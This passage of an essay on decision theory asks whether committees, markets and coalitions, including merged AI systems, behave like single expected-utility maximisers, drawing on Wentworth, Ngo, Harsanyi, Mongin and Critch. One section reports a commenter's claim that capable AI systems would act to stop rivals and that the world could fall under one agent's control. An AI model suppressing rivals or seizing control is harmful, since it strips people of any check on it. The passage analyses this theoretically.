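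Suppose a revolt against a dictator needs 60 of 100 citizens to succeed, and anyone who joins a smaller revolt is killed. All the citizens want the dictator gone and as few deaths as possible. If each expects only a handful of others to join, staying at home is best for their common goal, so nobody revolts.

Ngo also pointed out that agents with the same goal may not know they share it. Suppose Ann has something that is worth 10 to her goal if she keeps it. If she gives it to Bob, it is worth 11 if he shares her goal and nothing if he doesn't. She should give it to him only if she is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure that he shares her goal. Two agents with the same goal who are each only 90% sure that the other shares it will therefore keep things that the other could use better.

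This second argument doesn't apply to a team in Radner's sense, whose members have common interests and beliefs, if the members know they share them. Copies of one program that can inspect each other's code may come close to being such a team. Dai is right that "centralised" would be a poor name for them, since their control is scattered and only their goals are shared. But even perfect trust wouldn't make them as efficient as a centre, just as Ann and Bob, who trust each other completely, still lose a quarter of their games.

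Identical copies may not be robust either, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool them all. Even completely autonomous parts of an agent can fail together if they don't differ from one another.

### An honesty box

Ngo uses the honesty box as an example of procedural values at work among people with different terminal values. Customers in a small town take what they want from an unattended stall and leave the money. Dai objected that game theory already explains this, because somebody might see a theft, and the thief would lose far more in reputation than the goods are worth. If a bag of tomatoes costs £2 and a reputation for stealing is as bad as losing £500, theft is worse on average than paying whenever the chance of being seen is above 0.4%.

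Dai accepted that people can't calculate the best strategy every time, so they may store a rule such as "pay" and follow it even when everyone else is away on holiday. But he doubted that these rules matter much when the stakes are high.

Ngo thinks these cases show that game theory is the wrong framework for groups that act as agents. Game theorists usually start with each person's terminal values and derive a strategy from them. In Ngo's view, groups work by instilling rules of conduct in their members, for instance by rewarding some behaviour and punishing the rest. He therefore objects to describing honesty as a stored result, because the customer may never have worked it out.

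The two accounts mostly predict the same behaviour, but they differ about a clever customer who is certain that nobody will ever find out. If honesty is only a stored strategy, this customer should notice that it no longer helps and take the tomatoes without paying, whereas a customer who values honesty for its own sake will pay, however clever they are. Bob, who wouldn't cheat a friend to clear his debts, has values of this kind. Paying for the tomatoes is a waste only for someone who doesn't value honesty for its own sake.

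Procedural values can also make a group more efficient without centralising it. In a town where people pay at an unattended stall, the owner saves an assistant's wages and customers can buy tomatoes at any hour. Dai's main doubt was whether such values would hold when the stakes are high, and Ngo hasn't shown that they would.

### One agent or many

Other critics think distributed arrangements won't last. One commenter argued that a world with several very capable AI systems is unstable, because any system able to stop its rivals from progressing would do so rather than let one with different goals overtake it. The commenter added that systems at the same level would work together to hold back the rest.

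*Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* puts a similar idea in mathematical terms. Suppose the world can come under a single agent's control but can never escape it. If the chance of this happening is 1% in each decade, the total chance reaches 63% over a hundred decades and keeps rising towards certainty. But the essay adds that control by a single agent isn't inevitable. If the chance per decade starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total chance never exceeds 2%.

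The assumption that a world under one agent can never escape matters even more. If the chance of escaping were 2% per decade, and the chance of entering stayed at 1%, the world would spend only a third of its time under one agent in the long run.

Ngo's reply to a related criticism depends on such a way out. He agreed that power-sharing is unstable in the sense that countries often fall into dictatorship, but said that these countries tend to be overtaken by those that don't. A commenter answered that this would last only until machines could do most human work, and that democracies had been dominant only since about the eighteenth century. Neither side has evidence about a world in which rulers no longer need people's labour.

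Another critic argued that the parts of a successful agent lose their independence. A Portuguese man o' war, often mistaken for a jellyfish, is a colony of small, specialised animals that can't survive apart and together behave like a single animal. The critic expects the parts of any highly optimised agent to become similarly integrated, so that the best way to predict the agent is to treat it as one expected-utility maximiser. On this view, an agent might keep several incompatible models of the world, but they don't need to compete for control of its actions.

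Ngo accepts that the two descriptions would agree for a perfect planner. The chess program Stockfish can play moves that go against every ordinary principle of chess because it has calculated so many lines. But he thinks no real-world agent will plan that precisely until it is well past the point where people would call it superintelligent. Before then, an agent benefits from having a part that can warn that a clever plan will probably fail, even if that part can't identify the flaw. If the agent forced all its parts to use the same concepts, it would lose some of what they know.

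This is a good argument for consulting the parts, but it doesn't show that they need any power of their own. A dispatcher can ask her drivers which roads are flooded and still give all the orders. The drivers need autonomy when they can't reach her in time, or when her own judgement has failed.

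## Markets and committees as agents

A veto is the simplest power that part of an agent can have. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines a committee of two that changes its pizza order only if neither member objects. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, because one member would lose the topping they want.

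Nobody can pump money out of a committee whose members each have a veto. It accepts a trade only if no member ends up worse off, so no series of trades can leave it with the pizza it started with and a penny less. The three friends paid to go round in a circle because they voted by majority. Each swap in that circle makes one of them worse off, so with vetoes they would have kept their mushroom slice and their penny. A group can therefore avoid this kind of loss even when its members want different things.

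The committee still has no utility function, because it can lack a preference between two options even after one of them is slightly improved. Suppose one member prefers mushroom pizza and the other prefers pepperoni. Both like larger pizzas, but neither would give up their favourite topping for one. The committee will swap a small mushroom pizza for a large mushroom pizza, but it won't swap a small pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza of either size, or the reverse.

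### How many members it takes

Wentworth claims more generally that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided the preferences contain no cycles. He draws arrows from options to better ones and counts a chain of arrows as a preference, so the preferences he models are transitive by definition.

A standard construction shows why this works. Any two options that the agent doesn't rank can be ranked either way without creating a cycle, because a cycle would require the agent to already have the opposite preference. Filling gaps this way until every option has a place produces a complete ranking. The construction does this twice for each gap in the original preferences, once with each option ranked above the other, and gives each finished ranking to one committee member. The members agree wherever the agent had a preference, and at least two of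 them disagree at every gap.

This usually produces far more committee members than necessary. Mathematicians call the smallest number that works the order dimension of the preferences. The order dimension is two for the plain, pepperoni, mushroom and double-topping pizzas. It is three if there are three optional toppings and more is always better.

A large number of gaps in an agent's preferences doesn't necessarily require a large committee. A town that refuses to trade lives against beauty may have endless pairs of plans it can't rank, but two members can represent it. However, one reader of the essay calculated that if an agent's preferences over states of the world were a random pattern, the committee would need roughly as many members as the square root of the number of atoms in the world. Real preferences are probably much simpler, since people care about a limited number of things.

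Wentworth suspects that people contain several negotiating parts, but the mathematics describes only behaviour, and a single stubborn person could make the same choices as the pizza committee. He left choices with uncertain outcomes for later work, though economists already had a similar result for lotteries with known odds.

### Hidden wealth

The committee also helps explain choices that depend on how an agent reached its current state. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences look contradictory until we split "New York" into two states, one for each route. The traveller can't switch between these states, so has no preference between them, and a committee can represent the remaining preferences.

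Splitting states can greatly increase their number. Another reader proposed a diner who stops liking any topping as soon as they have it and then prefers whatever they haven't tried. Describing this diner requires a separate state for each combination of current topping and set of toppings tried so far, which makes 12 states for three toppings and 5,120 for ten.

In a market, the hidden part of the state is who owns what. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only traders in a market with 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. If each holds p peppers and m mushrooms, their utilities are

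Alice: 2 ln p + ln m

Bob: ln p + 2 ln m

where ln is the natural logarithm. One more pepper adds about 2/p to Alice's utility, and one more mushroom adds about 1/m, so a pepper is worth 2m/p mushrooms to her. To Bob it is worth m/(2p).

If Alice owns nearly everything, a pepper is worth about two mushrooms to her, and the market will give an outsider a mushroom for a pepper. If Bob owns nearly everything, a pepper is worth about half a mushroom to him, and the market will give an outsider a pepper for a mushroom. Smaller differences in wealth have the same effect.

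| Alice holds | Bob holds | A pepper is worth, to both | The market will give up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 20 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 1.25 mushrooms | A mushroom for a pepper |
| 50 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 50 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 0.8 mushrooms | A pepper for a mushroom |

In each row Alice and Bob agree on what a pepper is worth, so they have nothing to gain by trading with each other. The totals are the same in both rows, but the market prefers 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms to its holdings in the first row and rejects them in the second, so no utility function over the totals can represent its preferences.

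The two rows start from different distributions of wealth, but a market can also reach different distributions from the same start. Suppose the market in the first row receives a gift of 100 more peppers and 100 more mushrooms, and Alice and Bob then trade at a price that suits both. A pepper ends up worth about 1.6 mushrooms if Alice gets the gift, and about 0.8 if Bob gets it. An outsider who saw only the totals would see the same market accept the same gift, then buy peppers at one mushroom each in the first case and sell them at that price in the second.

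### When a market does act like one shopper

Economists call a single imagined utility maximiser whose choices match a whole group's a representative agent. In the 1950s the economist William Gorman worked out when a market's total purchases depend only on prices and total wealth, and not on who has the money. Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, a set of lecture notes, gives the condition. The highest utility that person i can reach with wealth w at prices p must have the form

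a<sub>i</sub>(p) + b(p) × w,

where a may differ between people but b must be the same for everyone.

Under this condition, everybody spends an extra pound in the same way, so moving a pound from one person to another leaves total purchases unchanged. Alice and Bob don't meet the condition, because she spends two-thirds of any extra money on peppers and he spends one-third. If £3 moves from her to him, total spending on peppers falls by £1. Shoppers with identical tastes meet the condition if they keep buying goods in the same proportions when they get richer. So do shoppers who all spend every extra pound on the same good.

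Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, test a different kind of representative. Its utility from the average person's goods must equal a weighted average of everyone's utilities, however the goods are divided. They prove this is possible only if everyone's utility is linear with the same slope. Suppose two people each have a utility equal to the square root of their coins, and one has 100 coins while the other has none. Their average utility is 5, but it would be about 7.1 if they split the coins equally, even though the average holding is 50 coins in both cases.

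This theorem rules out a convenient stand-in that many economic models use, but it doesn't rule out every utility function for a market. Oyama shows that a representative shopper does exist if wealth is always divided so as to maximise some fixed measure of social welfare. Suppose, for example, that a tax office keeps Alice's share of the market's wealth at s. The market will then act as if it maximised

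(1 + s) ln P + (2 − s) ln M,

where P and M are the total peppers and mushrooms. In the first row of the table s is two-thirds, and in the second it is one-third. For either share there is a perfectly good utility function. The market lacks a single one because nothing holds the share still.

### Side deals

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares disputed Wentworth's conclusion in a conversation with him. Soares first argued that a market could have preferences over who owns what, rather than over totals, and so treat "Alice gains a pepper" and "Bob gains a pepper" as different outcomes.

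Wentworth replied that the market would still pass up gains. Suppose it receives two offers:

1. Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms.
2. Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms.

A market made up of Alice and Bob is offered two trades. Alice vetoes the first because it would leave her worse off, and Bob vetoes the second for the same reason. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would end up where he started. The market is weakly efficient, since nobody can force it into a loss, but it isn't strongly efficient, because it misses a gain for Alice that would leave Bob no worse off.

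Soares thought that capable traders would instead accept both offers and have Alice hand Bob a pepper, leaving each one pepper better off. They could still benefit from cooperating if side payments were banned. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an offer gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

He granted that the traders' utility functions alone don't determine how to share such gains. Doubling all of Alice's utilities changes none of her choices, so adding her utilities to Bob's gives no meaningful total. The traders also need some shared idea of a fair split.

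Wentworth also noted that the pancreas and the brain won't make side deals over the body's energy supply, and that traders in real financial markets coordinate badly. Soares agreed that many present-day systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses, but he was talking about very capable agents. Wentworth was interested in what we can learn from bacteria, markets and people, and the veto committee may well describe those systems even if it doesn't describe very capable agents.

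### The pizza contract

Wentworth later decided that Soares was right about more than this. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that members of a veto committee have a reason to sign contracts that fill the gaps in the committee's preferences.

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
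| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. Under the contract, they give up these vetoes. The pair then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza or an anchovy pizza, and someone offers to replace mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they keep their pizza, and John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they both waive their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and their expected utilities rise to 2 and 2.5.

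The contract works less neatly if John and David have a 10% chance of holding mushroom and a 90% chance of holding anchovy, because David then gives way far more often than John.

| With a 10% chance of mushroom and 90% of anchovy | John expects | David expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep their vetoes | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Both waive them | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| John waives his, and David's waiver applies 1 time in 9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

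Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the pair draw lots when they sign the contract to decide whether each waiver applies. The odds are set so that the pair end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. Here, David's waiver applies one time in nine. The 10% chance of mushroom then becomes a 10% chance of pepperoni, and nothing else changes.

They can always find such odds, because anchovy becomes steadily more common as John's waiver becomes more likely and steadily less common as David's does. Other odds also benefit both men. With John's veto waived, both gain if the probability that David's waiver applies is between 1/18 and 2/9. John would prefer a probability near the top of this range and David one near the bottom, so they still have something to bargain over.

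Whatever the result of the draw, a utility function now fits the pair's choices. If David's waiver applies, their ranking is complete. If it doesn't, they still refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni, but they now rank both above mushroom and below sausage, so we can give the two toppings the same utility.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, some contract of this kind improves its prospects. Once no such trio remains, we can sort the options into groups so that the agent has no preference within a group and, for any two groups, prefers every option in one to every option in the other. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

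They have a reply to economists who deny that markets have representative agents. If a market has gaps of this kind, someone could design a contract that benefits everyone and charge for arranging it. One reader imagined neighbours who keep vetoing each other's building plans, and an entrepreneur who offers them a package of waivers that all of them would welcome.

### What the contract needs

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and acknowledge that it assumes the members expect the same offers. Suppose John thinks mushroom and anchovy are equally likely, but David is 90% sure of anchovy. John will sign only if David's waiver applies at least half as often as his own, but David will sign only if his waiver applies at most two-ninths as often as John's, so no draw of lots satisfies both.

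John and David could still bet on which pizza will arrive, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the deal possible. Disagreement can even make a contract easier to reach. If John were the one who was 90% sure of anchovy and David thought the two equally likely, each would expect to benefit from the other's waiver more often, and a much wider range of odds would suit them both.

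Enforcing the contract is a bigger problem. John loses a point by honouring it when they have mushroom and somebody offers anchovy, and David loses one when they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni. In a single round, whoever stands to lose the point would do better to break his promise, so the contract must still bind them after they see which pizza they have. A court might enforce it, or the two might keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again. Contracts also cost money to write, and the members may hide what they really want.

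In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, one reader pointed out that no later trade can reverse an outcome in which a member of the group has died. Wentworth accepted that the argument for adopting a complete ranking may fail when a necessary trade has no chance of happening. For instance, if nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, John gains nothing by letting David have his anchovies, so the pair could still adopt one but would have no reason to.

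An agent may also have good reasons for keeping what it has. Parents who would once have been equally happy with a different child wouldn't now exchange their child for another child plus a penny. They could avoid missing out on the penny by making themselves indifferent between children in advance, but few would want to. Under Wentworth and Lorell's argument, this reluctance is waste only if the description of outcomes treats having this child and having had this child taken away as the same kind of thing.

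### A short-sighted veto

Thornley objected that the contract outperforms only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, namely refusing any single trade that some member dislikes. He proposed comparing whole sequences of trades instead, much as Petersen's rule compares whole plans.

If John and David have mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they will accept the anchovy, because ending up with pepperoni is better for both than keeping mushroom. They don't need to complete their preferences first. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports this, since its results about strong efficiency apply to decision trees of any size.

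Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which offers are coming. When John and David are offered anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Thornley replied that they can use probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, which they would accept. Taking the anchovy then gives John an expected utility of 2, the same as mushroom, and David 2.5 instead of 1, so they should take it. At 40%, John expects only 1.8, so the pair can't rank the gamble against the mushroom, and neither choice is a mistake.

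He also saw a dilemma for Wentworth and Lorell. An agent that looks ahead can use his rule and miss nothing. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Their argument therefore requires something far-sighted to choose the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell had already said this, and suggested that a designer, evolution or the training of an AI system could fill the far-sighted role. This is a reasonable account of how some agents come to be, but it doesn't describe an agent noticing its own waste and reforming.

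If the members look ahead, the completed ranking will change over time. For example, if John and David learned that many vegetarians wanted to swap sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, both would value mushroom highly as something to trade, but less so as the time for trading ran out. Wentworth and Lorell therefore think the contract may have to specify a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

Thornley's rule works better for a single agent than for a real committee. When the pair have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, the rule may require David to accept the pepperoni, which he likes less. A single agent with gaps in its preferences can accept it without acting against any preference, because it doesn't rank anchovy above pepperoni. But David prefers anchovy, and he can block the trade if he still has his veto. John can foresee this, so he won't give up the mushroom unless David can bind himself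 to the plan.

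## Whether a coalition can become one expected-utility maximiser

John and David's contract fills the gaps in their shared ranking, but they still have separate goals. They could go further and hand every decision to a single agent that acts for both. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi worked out what such an agent would have to maximise.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi considered options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and made three assumptions about a group:

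- Each member maximises expected utility.
- The group's own ranking also maximises expected utility.
- The group respects unanimity, so if every member considers X at least as good as Y, the group does too.

As Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, states the result, the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. With two members, the sum is

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂,

where neither weight is negative.

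The proof assumes that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, so the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. Suppose the group's utility is 0 when Alice and Bob both get 0, 3 when Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 0, and 2 when Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. A coin toss between the last two cases gives each of them an expected utility of ½. Because the group maximises expected utility, the toss is worth 2.5 to it, and so is anything else that gives both of them ½. The same reasoning with other odds shows that the group's utility is three times Alice's plus twice Bob's. If either weight were negative, the group would oppose a gain for that member even when it left the other no worse off.

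The theorem doesn't determine which weights the group should use. Equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment, because the scale of each member's utilities is arbitrary.

We can reach the same sum without assuming that the group is coherent if we put Alice's and Bob's utilities on the axes of the graph that explained Wald's theorem. A point is Pareto-efficient if neither can gain unless the other loses. If Alice and Bob can toss coins to choose between arrangements, every Pareto-efficient point maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. One commenter used this graph to argue that two merging AI systems will become an expected-utility maximiser, because otherwise both could gain from a better merger. If the systems want a point in the middle of a straight edge, they can toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become.

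### Dividing a cake

Ngo doubts that anyone would want to merge on these terms. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and the merged agent will divide cakes between them. If it gives more weight to one person's utility, that person gets every cake. With equal weights, the agent is indifferent to who gets the cakes, so even a tiny incentive could lead it to give them all to one person.

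These extremes appear only because each extra slice is worth as much as the last. If each person's utility were the square root of their share, an agent that weighted Alice and Bob equally would cut the cake in half, and one that gave Alice twice Bob's weight would give her 80%.

Another commenter argued that the deal can be attractive even when every slice is worth the same. Suppose Alice and Bob have £12 to spend, and a coin toss will decide whose cakes cost £1 and whose cost £2. If each spends £6, each gets either 6 cakes or 3, an average of 4.5. If the agent spends all £12 on the person whose cakes are cheaper, each gets either 12 cakes or none, an average of 6.

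Ngo agreed, but replied that the deal fails if the bargaining is slightly less than ideal. Each party has a reason to lie about how hard it is to supply them with cake, and a party that learns no more cake is coming has a reason to leave. These objections concern how people would carry out the merger, not Harsanyi's mathematics.

### A fair toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to requiring a group to maximise expected utility. Suppose Alice and Bob have one cake that they can't cut, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it. A group that maximises expected utility and weights them equally is indifferent between giving it to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives both of them a chance. But an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a gamble to all of its prizes, so a group that prefers the toss violates the independence axiom.

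Scott Garrabrant, co-inventor of logical induction, rejects independence for a similar reason. He argues that rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through earlier or even hypothetical agreements. A group could do this by multiplying its members' expected utilities instead of adding them, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Giving the cake to either person then scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin for it scores ½ × ½ = ¼.

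If Alice wins the toss, giving her the cake still scores 0, while another toss scores ¼. The group would therefore pay a penny for a second toss, then another penny for a third, and so on, without ever handing out the cake. To avoid this, it must stick to its plan and give the cake to the winner, as McClennen's resolute chooser would. Machina defended such behaviour in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. Once she has tossed a coin for the treat, the child who lost has already had a fair chance.

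Danan describes two ways to relax the weighted sum by using a range of weights. In the first, a group ranks one option above another only when every weighting in the range agrees. This keeps independence, but the group can't rank the toss against giving Alice the cake. In the second, the group judges each option by its least favourable weighting. The group can then rank every option and prefers the toss, but it gives up independence. Danan suggests trying the first method and using the second where the first gives no answer.

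Defenders of Harsanyi reply that the toss can be part of the outcome. "Alice gets the cake after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Alice gets the cake because the merged agent favours her", and an expected-utility maximiser can prefer the former. This works if Alice or Bob cares about fairness, since the weighted sum already includes whatever they care about. But if neither does, both are indifferent between the two outcomes, and unanimity requires the merged agent to be indifferent too. Ngo is therefore right that the members can't add fairness as a separate value when they merge.

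### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi took the probabilities as known. If the members have their own beliefs, the result is an impossibility theorem. Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that a group ranking that obeys Savage's axioms and respects unanimity leads to some form of dictatorship if the members' probabilities or utilities differ in enough ways. With a stronger unanimity condition, no such ranking is possible unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

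Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They can make a bet in which whoever is right gains 1 point of utility and whoever is wrong loses 2. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so both want to bet. But the bet always lowers their total utility by 1, so an agent that weights them equally would refuse it, whatever it believes about the cake.

Changing the weights doesn't help. If Alice's utility counts double, we can halve her stakes, and the agent will refuse a bet that both of them want. An expected-utility maximiser can accept every such bet only if it adopts one person's beliefs and ignores the other person's utility.

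Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, found that even when a much wider class of preferences is allowed, consistent aggregation still requires everyone to maximise expected utility with the same beliefs. Incomplete preferences help a little. If each member has a range of probabilities and prefers an option only when it is better under every probability in their range, a group that forms its preferences the same way can give weight to everyone as long as the members' ranges overlap. But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, found that if members can regard some probabilities as more plausible than others, then even when their opinions differ only slightly, the group has to ignore somebody unless they all share a most plausible belief.

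### A robot that settles bets

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) asked what Alice and Bob should do instead. Alice and Bob own a robot that will see the cake and then divide it. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because each is 90% sure of being right. Both therefore prefer the second policy.

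No robot with fixed weights follows this policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is below a third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake. Between a third and two-thirds, it cuts the cake in half, and above two-thirds it gives Alice the whole cake. The colour can affect the choice only at the two boundaries, where the robot is indifferent, and even there one of the owners gets less than 27.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-efficient policy must use changing weights. After a series of observations o, the robot must choose the action that maximises

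w₁P₁(o)E₁ + w₂P₂(o)E₂.

Here P₁(o) is the probability Alice originally assigned to those observations, given the robot's actions. E₁ is her expected utility from the action under her updated beliefs, and P₂(o) and E₂ are the corresponding values for Bob. Influence over the robot therefore shifts toward whichever of them better predicted the observations.

Suppose the weights start equal and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. She now has 90% of the total, so she gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure, a red cake would have raised her share to 60%, and the robot would still have cut the cake in half. Betting would have given each of them an expected utility of only 18, less than an even split gives. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

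The earlier paper *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that the robot behaves like a single expected-utility maximiser with a strange view of the world. It acts as if a hidden coin flip had decided at the start whether Alice or Bob is the one whose beliefs are true and whose utility matters. The robot then treats a red cake as evidence about whose wishes count. Critch acknowledges that mixing facts and values in this way usually looks like a mistake, and that the hidden coin is a fiction.

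The fiction also makes it impossible to tell from the robot's choices what it believes. Its choices fit an agent that considers both colours equally likely and cares nine times as much about Alice as about Bob if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green. They fit an agent that is 90% sure of red equally well, if its utilities differ between the two states to compensate. Mongin found the same trade-off in his own problem in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. His impossibility result disappears if the utility of an outcome can depend in any way on the state of the world, but choices then no longer determine the probabilities. Alice and Bob can become one expected-utility maximiser this way only if we stop requiring a single identifiable set of beliefs.

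Critch's theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have nothing left to learn from those beliefs. If Alice knew that Bob had already seen the cake, she should revise her own belief instead of betting. The theorem doesn't rule out a bad deal for either of them, since "maximise Alice's utility and ignore Bob" is one of the policies it allows. And when a red cake appears, Bob gets nothing and would like to cancel the agreement.

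### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin would question whether the robot should settle such bets. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), written in 1997, he argued that a shared preference should not bind a group when its members hold it for conflicting reasons. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

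His argument concerns an impartial observer who must decide what is good for a group, whereas Critch's robot has owners who can refuse to build it. The observer may reasonably ignore a wish that rests on contradictory forecasts. But if Alice and Bob both expect to do better by betting, they have a reason to choose the robot that bets. That matters here because the coherence argument is about which agents people or other processes will produce.

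Economists who accept Mongin's point have looked for weaker versions of unanimity. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) requires the group to respect shared preferences only when the members almost agree about the probabilities. The group's utility is then again a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the group may hold any beliefs. But members can agree about a probability and still all be wrong because each lacks the others' information. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls this complementary ignorance. Suppose three horses race, Ann sees the first horse fall, and Bob sees the second fall. Each thinks the third horse has only a 1% chance, so both would bet against it, although their combined information shows that it won.

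A group can also go wrong by adopting a doubt that all its members share. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Both think the probability of the first state is between 20% and 80%. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would gain on average if the probability were 80%, and Bob would if it were 20%. Yet their combined payoff from the reform is −40 in either state. Kurata and Nakamura show that a group that always adopts such shared doubts must usually ignore the tastes of all but one member, even when all members have the same range of beliefs. They recommend adopting shared doubts only where the members want the same things.

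### The price of honesty

So far we have assumed that the merged agent knows its members' utilities. In practice, it would usually have to ask them, and each member could gain by exaggerating. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem can make full efficiency impossible even when two people trade a single item.

Suppose the owner and a possible buyer each value the item at an amount drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and each knows only their own value. An agent that knew both values would transfer the item whenever the buyer valued it more, which would happen half the time. The average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a transfer as zero.

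A scheme could make honesty safe by having the buyer pay the seller's reported value and the seller receive the buyer's reported value, so that neither person's report affects their own price. But each would then get the whole gain from every trade, so together they would receive twice what the trade creates, and an outsider would have to pay the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no scheme avoids such a shortfall if it makes every worthwhile trade and both people take part voluntarily, knowing their own values.

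The best voluntary scheme that pays for itself achieves an average gain of 9/64. It can use sealed bids, with the buyer and seller trading at the midpoint of their bids if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer bids less than her true value and the seller asks for more than his, so they miss trades that would bring only small gains.

| Scheme | They trade when | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
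| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent knows both values | The buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Sealed bids | The buyer's value is higher by at least ¼ | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of ½ | The buyer's value is above ½ and the seller's is below it | 1/8 | 75% |

Alice and Bob can recover the missing 16% if they sign a contract before either of them knows what the item will be worth, and can't leave afterwards. Economists worked out schemes of this type in the 1970s. Here, the item goes to whoever reports the higher value, and the buyer pays the seller

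¼ + (b² − s²)/2,

where b and s are the buyer's and seller's reports, even if the item stays where it is. If one of them is honest, the other does best by being honest too. Each expects to gain 1/12 when they sign. But a buyer who later finds that the item is worthless to her will get nothing and pay 1/12 on average, so she would leave if she could.

The result therefore allows two people with private wishes to act as one efficient agent, but only if they can bind themselves early. This is a problem for Ngo's ideal of a coalitional agent, because a coalition whose members keep their wishes private and remain free to leave can't always be as efficient as a centralised agent that knows everything.

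### Bargaining over procedures

In 2025 Ngo proposed that agents who want to form a coalition should bargain over how to make decisions, not over a shared utility function or a complete policy. A complete policy can be Pareto-efficient, but the members would have to foresee every situation, and the policy gives no guidance in any they missed. A decision procedure can handle new problems. For example, the members might each control one type of decision, take turns at random, vote between two options, or let one member choose whom to put in charge.

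He wants procedures to be incentive-compatible, so that members have no reason to lie or cheat. His best-known example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. This guarantees each person at least half the cake by their own valuation, but it doesn't always reward honesty. If Alice knows that Bob cares only about the cherry on top, she can cut a thin slice with the cherry on it and keep the rest.

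Ngo then describes what the inside of a coalitional agent might look like, with a different mechanism for each task.

| Task | Mechanism | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forming beliefs | A prediction market | Subagents profit by correcting one another's forecasts |
| Choosing actions | An auction for the right to act | One plan needs control of all its steps |
| Settling values | A vote by random ballot | No later event shows which values were right |

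The market resembles logical induction, and the auction comes from the theory of bounded inductive agents. Ngo expects that subagents won't bid more than the reward they foresee. One reader objected that a subagent might overbid now to mislead its rivals and profit later.

In a random ballot, every member names a favourite option, and the agent picks one ballot at random and follows it. Ngo takes this from the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, who model moral uncertainty as a parliament. Members always do best by naming their true favourite, since a ballot matters only when the agent draws it. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, only procedures of this kind give members no reason to vote dishonestly and never pick an option that everyone ranks below another.

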